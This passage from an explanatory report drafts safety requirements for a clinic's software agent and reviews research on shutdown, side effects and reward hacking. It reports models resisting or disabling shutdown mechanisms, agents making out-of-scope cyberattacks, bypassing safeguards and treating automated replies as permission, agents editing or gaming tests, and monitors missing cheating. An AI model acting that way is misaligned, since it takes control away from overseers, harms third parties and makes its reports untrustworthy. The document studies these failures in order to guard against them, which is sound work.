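These agents pass up coins they could have collected in a longer run, with no limit on how many. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax. Some of it is intended, and if the clinic wants the agent to work longer, staff can extend the run themselves. The loss matters more for an agent that has to keep itself running without help, such as one on a spacecraft.

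*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends the opposite design, an agent whose final goal is to be shut down. If it escaped people's control, it would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had already objected that such an agent might do harm to get people to press the shutdown button. Goldstein considers this objection less serious than it sounds.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) returns to the criteria of Soares and colleagues. Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. Safety takes strict priority over the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh a loss of obedience. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise argues that shutdown commands need strict priority.

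Nayebi proves that the design is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game, and bounds the probability of a violation over longer runs when the scores learned in training are slightly wrong. He also proves that no general method can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, although it can be checked over a fixed number of steps. An agent that puts staying stoppable strictly above everything else might also spend all its time checking that it can be stopped, a problem Soares and colleagues had already noticed.

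### Shutdown tests on language models

In tests, several language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Unclear instructions explain much of this behaviour, but perhaps not all. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. According to Thorstad's summary, three leading models resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow shutdown. An instruction to allow it cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The firmest wording cut Grok 4's rate to 2%.

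Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over the task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes newer experiments in which, in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts had not stressed the importance of completing any goal. That rules out such emphasis as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the models would have disobeyed a clear order to leave the mechanism alone.

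For the clinic, a clear instruction takes little effort to write and is worth including. However, the models that Schlatter and colleagues tested were less likely to obey such an instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing text where a developer would naturally put it. A stop mechanism that depends on wording is therefore a poor substitute for one that the agent cannot access.

### Whether people use the switch well

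People tend to rely on automated advice even when they can check it, which is known as automation bias. For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those students responded to about 59% of the events the aid failed to report, while students without an aid responded to 97%.

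Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions from an AI system, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

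Ben Green found that policy had largely ignored this kind of evidence. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what most of them ask. Such policies can then make matters worse, by giving a faulty system the appearance of supervision and shifting the blame to the person supervising it. Green wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. (Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions automation bias by name.)

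Later research supports his caution. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI alone. Most of the experiments tested joint decisions rather than emergency stops, so the findings are more relevant to approving the agent's changes than to pressing its stop button.

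The off-switch game shows how much is lost when oversight is poor. If a receptionist approves every merge, deferring is worth 10 points, the same as if the agent had acted at once. A good reviewer would add 18 points, which the clinic loses even though it pays for a reviewer. Slowing down the approvals might help, but a clinic with 40 tickets a day will be tempted to speed them up.

### The switch as a target

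Anyone who can stop the agent can use that power against the clinic. An attacker with a stolen staff password could stop the agent every morning, or roll its software back to an old version with a known security hole. Attackers could also disable the off switch before launching another attack. Proposals to build kill switches into AI hardware raise the same problem on a larger scale.

The clinic should therefore make the agent easy to stop and hard to restart. If a false alarm means half an hour of booking on paper, any member of staff can have the power to stop the agent. Misusing a rollback does more damage than misusing a stop, so the clinic should allow rollbacks only to approved versions with no known security holes, and ask two people to authorise a restart. Staff also need a way to stop the agent when the network is down, such as a physical switch on the server that runs it.

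### A draft requirement for the clinic agent

The draft tests the mechanism, the agent and the staff separately, because good results for one reveal little about the others:

> Any staff member on duty shall be able to stop the agent at any time. Within 10 seconds, the access layer shall refuse every write from the agent and from any program it has written, edited or scheduled, and the database shall cancel unfinished changes. Staff shall still be able to read the calendar. Within 30 minutes, two staff members following written instructions shall restore the last approved version of the software without losing any patient's booking. The agent shall have no permission to change the access layer or the backups. As evidence, an independent tester shall stop the agent at 299 random moments on a full copy of the system, including 150 times after the agent has read a message announcing the stop.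 Every stop shall be complete and on time, with no attempt by the agent to prevent it. Staff shall complete ten restorations within the time limit. Over three months, the tester shall also plant 30 harmful changes in the agent's live work, affecting only volunteers' bookings, without telling staff when. In at least 28 cases, staff shall stop the agent within an hour of the change. The clinic shall repeat all the tests every year and whenever the agent's model or tools change.

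The 299 clean stops support the claim, at 95% confidence, that at most 1 in 100 stops fails. They take about 25 hours at five minutes each. The 150 announced stops support a weaker claim, that the agent tries to prevent at most 1 in 50 such stops. The clinic can claim that staff overlook at most 1 in 5 harmful changes of the kinds planted if there are no more than two misses in 30 drills. This standard is modest, but few clinics could currently show that they meet it.

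The drills are the weakest evidence here, because they make errors more common than usual. Thirty planted errors in three months come to about one in every 120 tickets, whereas real ones may be ten times rarer. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half the images, and 30% of targets that appeared in one image in a hundred. Staff who catch 28 planted errors during the drills may therefore miss a real one when errors are rare. Planting errors all year would keep staff alert, but each one takes time they would otherwise spend on patients.

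## Avoiding negative side effects

A stop button helps only if someone notices the damage, but an agent can damage things nobody is watching. In one version of the vase example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot earns reward only for carrying a box across a room, and a vase is in its way.

A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its objective neither rewards nor penalises. A designer could penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such possibility. Amodei and colleagues think a general remedy is worth looking for because different tasks share many side effects; for example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Amodei and colleagues also expect unplanned changes to be bad on average, since people have usually arranged their surroundings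 to suit themselves.

### Side effects, reward hacking and harm

An inspector can tell a side effect from reward hacking by checking whether the job was done. A robot that breaks a vase while delivering a box has still delivered the box, whereas an agent that hacks its reward scores well without doing its job. Suppose an agent is asked to repair a clinic's appointment reminders. If it repairs them but restarts the server and wipes some half-finished bookings, the lost bookings are a side effect. If it deletes the failing test and leaves the reminders broken, it has hacked its reward.

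Many side effects do no harm, such as an extra line in a log file, and some are welcome, such as a repair that also makes the calendar faster. An agent can also do harm by carrying out a harmful request exactly, as when a ticket asks it to delete the wrong patient's record. A requirement about negative side effects covers neither the harmless changes nor the harmful request. (Harm done while an agent is still learning belongs to safe exploration.)

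### A price on change

Most proposals subtract a penalty for change from the reward:

score = R(s, a) − λ × d(s′, b).

Here s′ is the state after the action, b is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart they are, and λ sets how much the difference counts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* why a penalty can work better than a ban. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban on irreversible actions would stop it from making one. With a suitable λ, the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through a vase doesn't exceed the penalty for breaking the vase.

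### What to compare with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it penalizes the agent for changes that other people make, so the agent can gain by preventing them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated grid of squares, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With two of the three measures they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. A clinic agent trained this way might undo the bookings that receptionists make during the day.

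The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But it may have a reason to undo its own good work. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it lasts. Under most of the penalties that used this baseline, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. Similarly, a clinic agent could recover a lost booking, close the ticket and then delete the booking.

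*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which supposes that the agent skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing it later. However, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Designers can address this by comparing simulated futures with and without the action.

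Even that misses some cases. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends going back to the inaction baseline.

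That fixes the door example but brings back the risk of the agent returning a rescued vase to the belt. The agent should reverse the effects of opening the door but not the rescue, because somebody wanted the rescue. A baseline that describes only what would have happened doesn't include that information.

### How to measure the difference

State distance measures side effects by counting the things that differ from the baseline. It treats a box moved along a wall the same as a box wedged in a corner, although only the first is easy to move back. The measure also depends on how the designer describes the world. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of a spinning fan, which could count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on the description.

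Relative reachability, from the 2018 work by Krakovna and colleagues, measures lost options. Let Reach(x; y) be the expected value of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y by the best route, and γ is a number such as 0.99. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The deviation is the average loss over all |S| states:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ_y max(Reach(b; y) − Reach(s; y), 0).

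A box in a corner scores badly because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline. It gave any irreversible action the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase could break ninety-nine more with no further penalty.

Attainable utility, the measure that Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces states with N auxiliary goals, which the designer may generate at random. If V_i(s) is the best score the agent could get on goal i from state s, then

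d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σ_i |V_i(s) − V_i(b)|.

Some side-effect penalties count gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve, because an agent that disables its off switch can achieve more than before. Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties with and without gains in a gridworld with an off switch, using the inaction baseline (what would have happened if the agent had done nothing). Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, and agents penalised for any change left it alone. However, agents penalised for any change may also avoid improvements that people would welcome.

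The future-task approach turns the penalty into a bonus. Somebody may later give the agent another task in the same place, and F(i) is the probability of task i. Let n_i(s) be the number of steps the task would take from the agent's state and n_i(b) the number from the inaction baseline. Apart from a factor for whether the current task has ended, the bonus is

β × Σ_i F(i) × E[γ^max(n_i(s), n_i(b))],

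where β sets the importance of future tasks. With γ = 0.9, a task that takes two steps from the baseline and five from the agent's state contributes 0.59 instead of 0.81. If the agent has broken the vase, tasks that need it contribute nothing. If a customer has eaten the sushi, tasks that need the sushi are impossible from the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by snatching the dish. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this bonus never rewards interference in environments without chance events. In those environments, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

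### The vase in numbers

Suppose the route through the vase earns the robot 8 and the route around it earns 6. There is one auxiliary goal, and breaking the vase lowers its attainable value from 1 to 0. The scores are then

through the vase: 8 − λ × 1
around the vase: 6 − λ × 0,

so the robot goes around only if λ is greater than 2.

A very large λ can stop the robot from doing useful work, because useful work also changes things. Suppose the designer adds a second auxiliary goal, whose value falls by 0.5 whichever way the robot moves the box, and sums the two penalties instead of averaging them. Going around now scores 6 − 0.5λ, which is less than the 0 for standing still when λ is above 12. The designer has to find a value between 2 and 12 without knowing about the vase in advance.

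Averaging the penalty over many goals changes these limits. If the designer uses 30 goals and breaking the vase affects only one of them, λ has to be above 60. If no auxiliary goal concerns the vase, the penalty for breaking it is zero, and the robot takes the route through it however large λ is.

Random goals have worked better than this might suggest. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough in their gridworlds, which they took as evidence that an action that damages one goal usually damages many. Gridworlds make this easier, though, because a random goal there assigns a value to every possible state of the world. If a robot's model of the room left out the vase, none of its goals would concern the vase.

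Nobody has a reliable way of setting λ in advance. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values in their 2018 experiments and kept the one that did best on a hidden score that took the side effect into account. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a designer who had such a score could use it as the objective. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents and adjusts λ during use. This requires somebody to recognise bad outcomes as they occur.

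### The SafeLife experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a video game in which researchers can test these ideas. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, where each square of a grid is alive or dead and simple rules about its neighbours determine whether it lives at the next step, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns stand nearby and don't affect its score.

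Each type of task has 100 fixed test levels on a 26-by-26 grid. The tester scores side effects by running the level once with the agent and once without it, then measuring how far the green cells would have to move to turn one result into the other. An agent that causes no side effects scores zero. Wainwright and Eckersley kept this score out of training because an agent trained on it might learn to protect only green cells.

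Agents trained only for points caused 30% to 50% fewer side effects once they stopped moving about aimlessly early in training, but they improved no further. Penalizing changes from the starting state helped somewhat in levels where nothing else moved. In levels with spawners, which create new cells at random, the penalty made side effects worse because it led the agent to destroy the spawners.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small network to compress what it saw into one number. That number became the goal. They then compared the penalised agent with one trained only for points, usually over five million steps and with 20 runs per task:

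| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Points, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

It is surprising that one automatically generated goal achieved these reductions. But the agents played the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew. The crude starting-state penalty prevented more damage in two of the four tasks, but its agents scored fewer points, and near the spawners they usually scored none. With a high enough λ, the attainable-utility agent stopped moving.

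### What testers count in language-model agents

A language-model agent works with files, databases and websites, where nobody can calculate the reachability of every state. Testers can instead count how often the agent uses systems or performs operations without permission, and how often it runs destructive commands, such as those that delete or overwrite data. They can also compare the system after a task with a copy the agent never touched, which serves as the inaction baseline.

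The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found scope violations in its own tests in summer 2026. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and had live internet access to download tools. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's maintainer refused the code.

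SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI attributed the behaviour to the agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective. This resembles the robot and the vase, since an objective of capturing a target gives no weight to a stranger's software project. Willison found the behaviour entirely unsurprising, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Those conditions limit what the count shows about everyday use, but the actions were still unauthorised.

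AISI then ran similar tests entirely in simulation, again without the classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack on other people's software in more than a quarter of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in well under a tenth of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI mainly cautioned that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

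Another test ranked the two newer models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation in which Astra received 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard on a live system. In another, it bypassed an application's access controls and created users directly in the database. The clinic agent could do either. The two results are compatible because they come from different sets of tasks, but a requirement that cites "the rate of scope violations" without naming the tasks could favour either model.

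In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* gives a slightly different reason, that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests.

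### Does "stay in scope" solve the problem?

A rule about scope has advantages over an impact penalty because an inspector can check it against a log, a guard can enforce it, and nobody has to choose λ. It is probably the better place for a clinic to start. But somebody still has to define the scope, which brings back much of the original difficulty.

OpenAI writes that the prompt in the summer tests named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were out of scope. It left open the status of systems on neither list, which include almost everything on the internet. AISI later rewrote its instructions for the simulated tests to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Punto Informatico reports that Astra justified some attacks by saying they were not dangerous or not forbidden.

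Permission can be unclear too. Astra often asked before attacking and got an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A table of permissions in the access layer avoids this because the layer doesn't interpret replies.

An agent can also leave its scope without causing damage. According to Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI knew of no real-world harm from the 19 actions, although every one broke the rules. Damage within the agent's scope matters more to the clinic. The agent has permission to change appointments, so it could delete a hundred while tidying up duplicates without leaving its scope. A narrower scope that ruled out deletions would prevent this, but would also stop the agent from removing the duplicates.

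Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, suggest another way to decide which effects are unacceptable. They start from rights against interference, such as the protection of life and property, and count a behaviour as acceptable if a designated body of adjudicators would judge it so. The AI system would learn to predict those judgements and drop plans it expects the adjudicators to reject. The proposal is meant for more advanced future systems, and the technical work remains to be done. For the clinic, the lesson is that someone should have the authority to rule on changes that no list covers.

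### A draft requirement for the clinic agent

The draft counts both attempts to leave the scope and unrequested changes within it:

An agent that handles tickets for a clinic must change only what each ticket calls for. This requirement covers the kinds of tickets the clinic received in the past year, with staff and other programs working as usual. Before each trial, a staff member who has not seen the agent's work lists the changes the ticket calls for. An independent tester makes two copies of the clinic's system, runs the agent on one, replays the same staff activity on both, and moves both clocks forward seven days. A script then lists every difference between the copies in records, files, permissions, scheduled jobs and outgoing messages. Two reviewers set aside the requested changes and any on an agreed list of harmless ones, such as log entries. At most 1 in 100 tickets may leave any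 other difference or lead the agent to attempt an operation outside its permission table, at 95% confidence. To show this, the tester must run 299 randomly drawn tickets and find no such difference or attempt. The agent must also complete at least 240 of those tickets correctly, and the developer must not use the test results to train it.

Running both clocks forward lets the test catch delayed effects, such as a scheduled job that deletes bookings on Sunday night. An agent that does nothing would again fail, because it must complete at least 240 tickets. Banning training on the results removes the agent's incentive to hide or reverse changes just to match the untouched copy. Staff spend about 50 hours on the lists of requested changes, at ten minutes a ticket.

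The comparison between the two copies is the weakest part of this draft. The replay repeats what staff did on the original day, but real staff would have reacted to the agent's changes, perhaps by phoning a patient or booking someone into a slot that had just opened. The script also finds only differences inside the computer. If the agent moves an appointment by an hour to fulfil a ticket, and the patient's hospital transport no longer fits the new time, both reviewers will see only the requested change.

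## Avoiding reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it scores well on the stated objective but defeats the designer's purpose. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, designers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes and earns the full reward without cleaning the office.

The clinic agent, rewarded for closed tickets and passing tests, could do something similar. Suppose a ticket reports that patients with morning appointments get no reminders, and one test checks whether a made-up patient, Ana Ruiz, gets a reminder for her 9 a.m. appointment. If the agent adds a line of code that sends a reminder just to Ana Ruiz, the test passes, but real patients with morning appointments still get no reminders.

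### Tampering and honest mistakes

The agent could also leave the reminder code alone and edit the program that counts passing tests, which researchers call reward tampering. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) treats this as a special case of reward hacking, since a corrupted score is another imperfect proxy for the true one. An inspector should still record it separately because it has a different remedy. The developer can deny the agent write access to the scoring program, but access restrictions can't stop it from writing useless code that passes the tests.

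Honest mistakes differ from reward hacking. Lehman (2019) points out in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that an agent with the right objective can still do harm while it learns. The clinic agent might misread the ticket and repair the email reminders instead of the text messages. A tester can often distinguish such a mistake from reward hacking by changing the tests, without having to guess what the agent intended. The misreading will probably persist whatever the tests check, whereas code written to pass a test with Ana Ruiz as the patient will change if the test patient becomes Tom Hall.

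### Six causes

It is tempting to blame each case on a careless designer. Amodei and colleagues argue that the cases have general causes, and they list six:

| Cause | How it could arise at the clinic |
|---|---|
| The agent or its designer can observe the goal only partly | The tests check that the software sent a reminder, not that the patient received it |
| Complicated systems contain more faults to exploit | A bug in the test program counts a crashed test as a pass |
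| The goal is abstract, so a learned model has to judge it | A model that scores replies for politeness gives top marks to a meaningless phrase |
| Goodhart's law | Closed tickets stop tracking solved problems once closing them earns reward |
| Feedback loops | The software lists popular slots first, which makes them more popular |
| The score is stored somewhere in the agent's surroundings | The agent edits the file that records passing tests |

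Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that cleans an office. As long as the robot is trying to clean, using more bleach probably means it has cleaned more of the office. But if the designer rewards it for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring the bottle down the drain.

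Amodei and colleagues suggest several partial remedies. Combining different rewards makes a hack harder to find, although some hacks exploit all of them at once. Capping the reward removes the gain from extreme strategies, but it doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes, because the robot's score looks normal.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Let J_proxy(π) be the total that policy π can expect under the proxy reward, and J_true(π) the total under the true one. The pair of rewards is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

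J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Suppose the clinic has 100 tests and could somehow score the real worth of a repair from 0 to 100:

| Policy | Tests passed (proxy) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault honestly | 90 | 80 |
| Write code only to satisfy the tests | 100 | 10 |

The second policy passes 10 more tests than the first but scores 70 points lower on true value, so the test count is hackable. The honest repair fails 10 tests, perhaps because those tests are faulty, as many tests in SWE-bench Verified were.

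A reward that leaves something out isn't always hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

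### Why almost every useful proxy is hackable

The safe proxy in that example stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads. Its expected reward is 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

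Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a world with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies under consideration identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains all the small variations around some policy.

The proof is easiest to follow for agents that can pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. If the two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. An agent that chooses the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise can reach any value in between. Any other policy π is therefore worth the same as a mixture with some λ = α under the proxy, and the same as a mixture with some λ = β under the true reward. If α is 0.7 and β is 0.3, the mixture with λ = 0.5 is worse than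 π under the proxy but better under the true reward, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. The same argument rules out any difference between α and β, so they must be equal for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies alike.

With a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. But this guarantee usually doesn't apply in practice, because a neural network gives probabilities for its actions and training can adjust them by tiny amounts. Considering only policies that already score almost as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains these small variations.

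Almost every system, good or bad, would therefore fail a requirement that "the reward function shall be unhackable". A developer could meet it with a constant reward, which teaches the agent nothing, or with a reward that ranks policies exactly as the clinic would, in which case nobody would need a proxy.

The definition is also stricter than a clinic needs. It counts policies that training would never reach, such as a dishwashing robot that neglects the dishes and solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward by no means guarantees hacking, and they recommend validating the trained policy before deployment. A requirement can follow that advice by limiting how often the trained agent hacks on stated tasks. An inspector can count those hacks, and some agents may meet the limit.

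### A definition with a baseline

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a looser definition that depends on a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less of the true reward than the base policy.

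In one traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives normally. Self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the slip roads, so the motorway flowed freely while the drivers behind them on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

For the clinic, the base policy could be the agent's previous version. If that version's repairs were worth 60 on average, then code written for the tests, worth 10, is reward hacking, and the honest repair, worth 80, is not. Because the definition compares averages, an agent that fakes one repair in twenty and does the rest very well could still beat the old version, so it would not count as hacking. The definition is more useful to a developer choosing a training method than to a clinic that needs to know whether it can trust a particular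 repair.

It does lead to a useful guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward, and let D (the χ² divergence) measure how far the trained policy's situations and actions have moved from those of the base policy. With gains in standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)).

D measures how far the agent moves into unfamiliar situations. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 when D is 1. When D is 4, this lower bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out hacking. The developer should therefore penalise the agent for increasing D.

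Limiting how much an agent's individual actions change may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The effects of slightly smaller doses add up over time, so a policy with nearly normal doses could still take patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The base policy scored −72,600 on the true reward, and unrestricted training on the proxy lowered that to −599,000. Penalising changes from the base policy's choice of dose gave −73,400 at best. Penalising changes in both glucose levels and doses gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward.

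An inspector applying the guarantee would need the true reward to calculate r. For a clinic, that means people would still have to judge a sample of the agent's repairs, even with the formula.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Amodei and colleagues proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that an honest agent would leave alone. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a similar principle in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. If a function should return 4, for example, the altered test might require 5. In a second version, the tests required both 4 and 5. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any model that passed had broken these rules.

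The altered tests can be faulty, so for the larger tasks Zhong and colleagues ran each one against the official solution and the unchanged code. They discarded any task that either one passed, which left 349 tasks drawn from SWE-bench Verified. They also made 103 shorter tasks, each involving a single function.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the larger tasks with one wrong expectation and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the short tasks with one wrong expectation. Companies have since replaced the models in the study, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but the gap between the larger and short tasks shows how much a hacking rate depends on the work. The clinic agent's work looks more like the larger tasks.

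Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test, or that counted the test's calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second. In one case, GPT-5 created a value that compared as equal to any text.

Some passes were worse than others. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once reversed a planted false check and explained why the check was wrong, which left a correct test. An inspector should record that it disobeyed an instruction not to touch the tests, but the clinic would much rather have that failure than a value that compares equal to everything.

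Cheating fell sharply under some conditions:

| Change | Tasks with contradictory tests | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Larger | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | Larger | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | Larger | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to hand over a task had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only worked well for the Claude models, which cheated mainly by editing them, but OpenAI's models also cheated in other ways. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. For the clinic, read-only tests and a way to hand over a ticket have few drawbacks, though staff would have to approve any change to the tests.

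An impossible task measures what an agent does when it cannot succeed honestly, a situation that is rare in ordinary work. If the clinic handles 40 tickets a day and 1% of them have a test that contradicts the request, an agent that cheats on 54% of those would fake a repair about once every five days. The clinic would have to estimate the actual percentage of such tickets from its own records.

### Hidden tests and transcripts

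To check for reward hacking on ordinary coding tickets, a tester can write a second set of tests that the agent never sees. A genuine fix might pass 90 of the 100 visible tests and 88 of the 100 hidden ones, while code written just to pass the visible tests might pass all 100 of them but only 12 of the hidden ones. A large gap is a good reason to read the code, but it doesn't prove hacking, because a hidden test may check for something the ticket never mentioned.

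Testers can also read the transcript, the record of the agent's actions and any reasoning it wrote down. This takes so long that they often have another language model do it. Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as monitors on runs in which the agent had certainly cheated. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short tasks but only 42% to 65% on the larger ones. One monitor accepted an agent's explanation that its wrong code preserved "backward compatibility".

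If a monitor misses half the hacks, a clean result is weaker evidence that no hacking occurred, as with a script that misses half the double bookings. Impossible tasks are useful here too, because they provide known cases of cheating for measuring how many the monitor misses.

### How to score a run that cheated

Even after testers find the cheating, they have to decide what to do with those runs. In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on the scoring rule, according to figures that Research & Development World reports:

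| Treatment of runs that cheated | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

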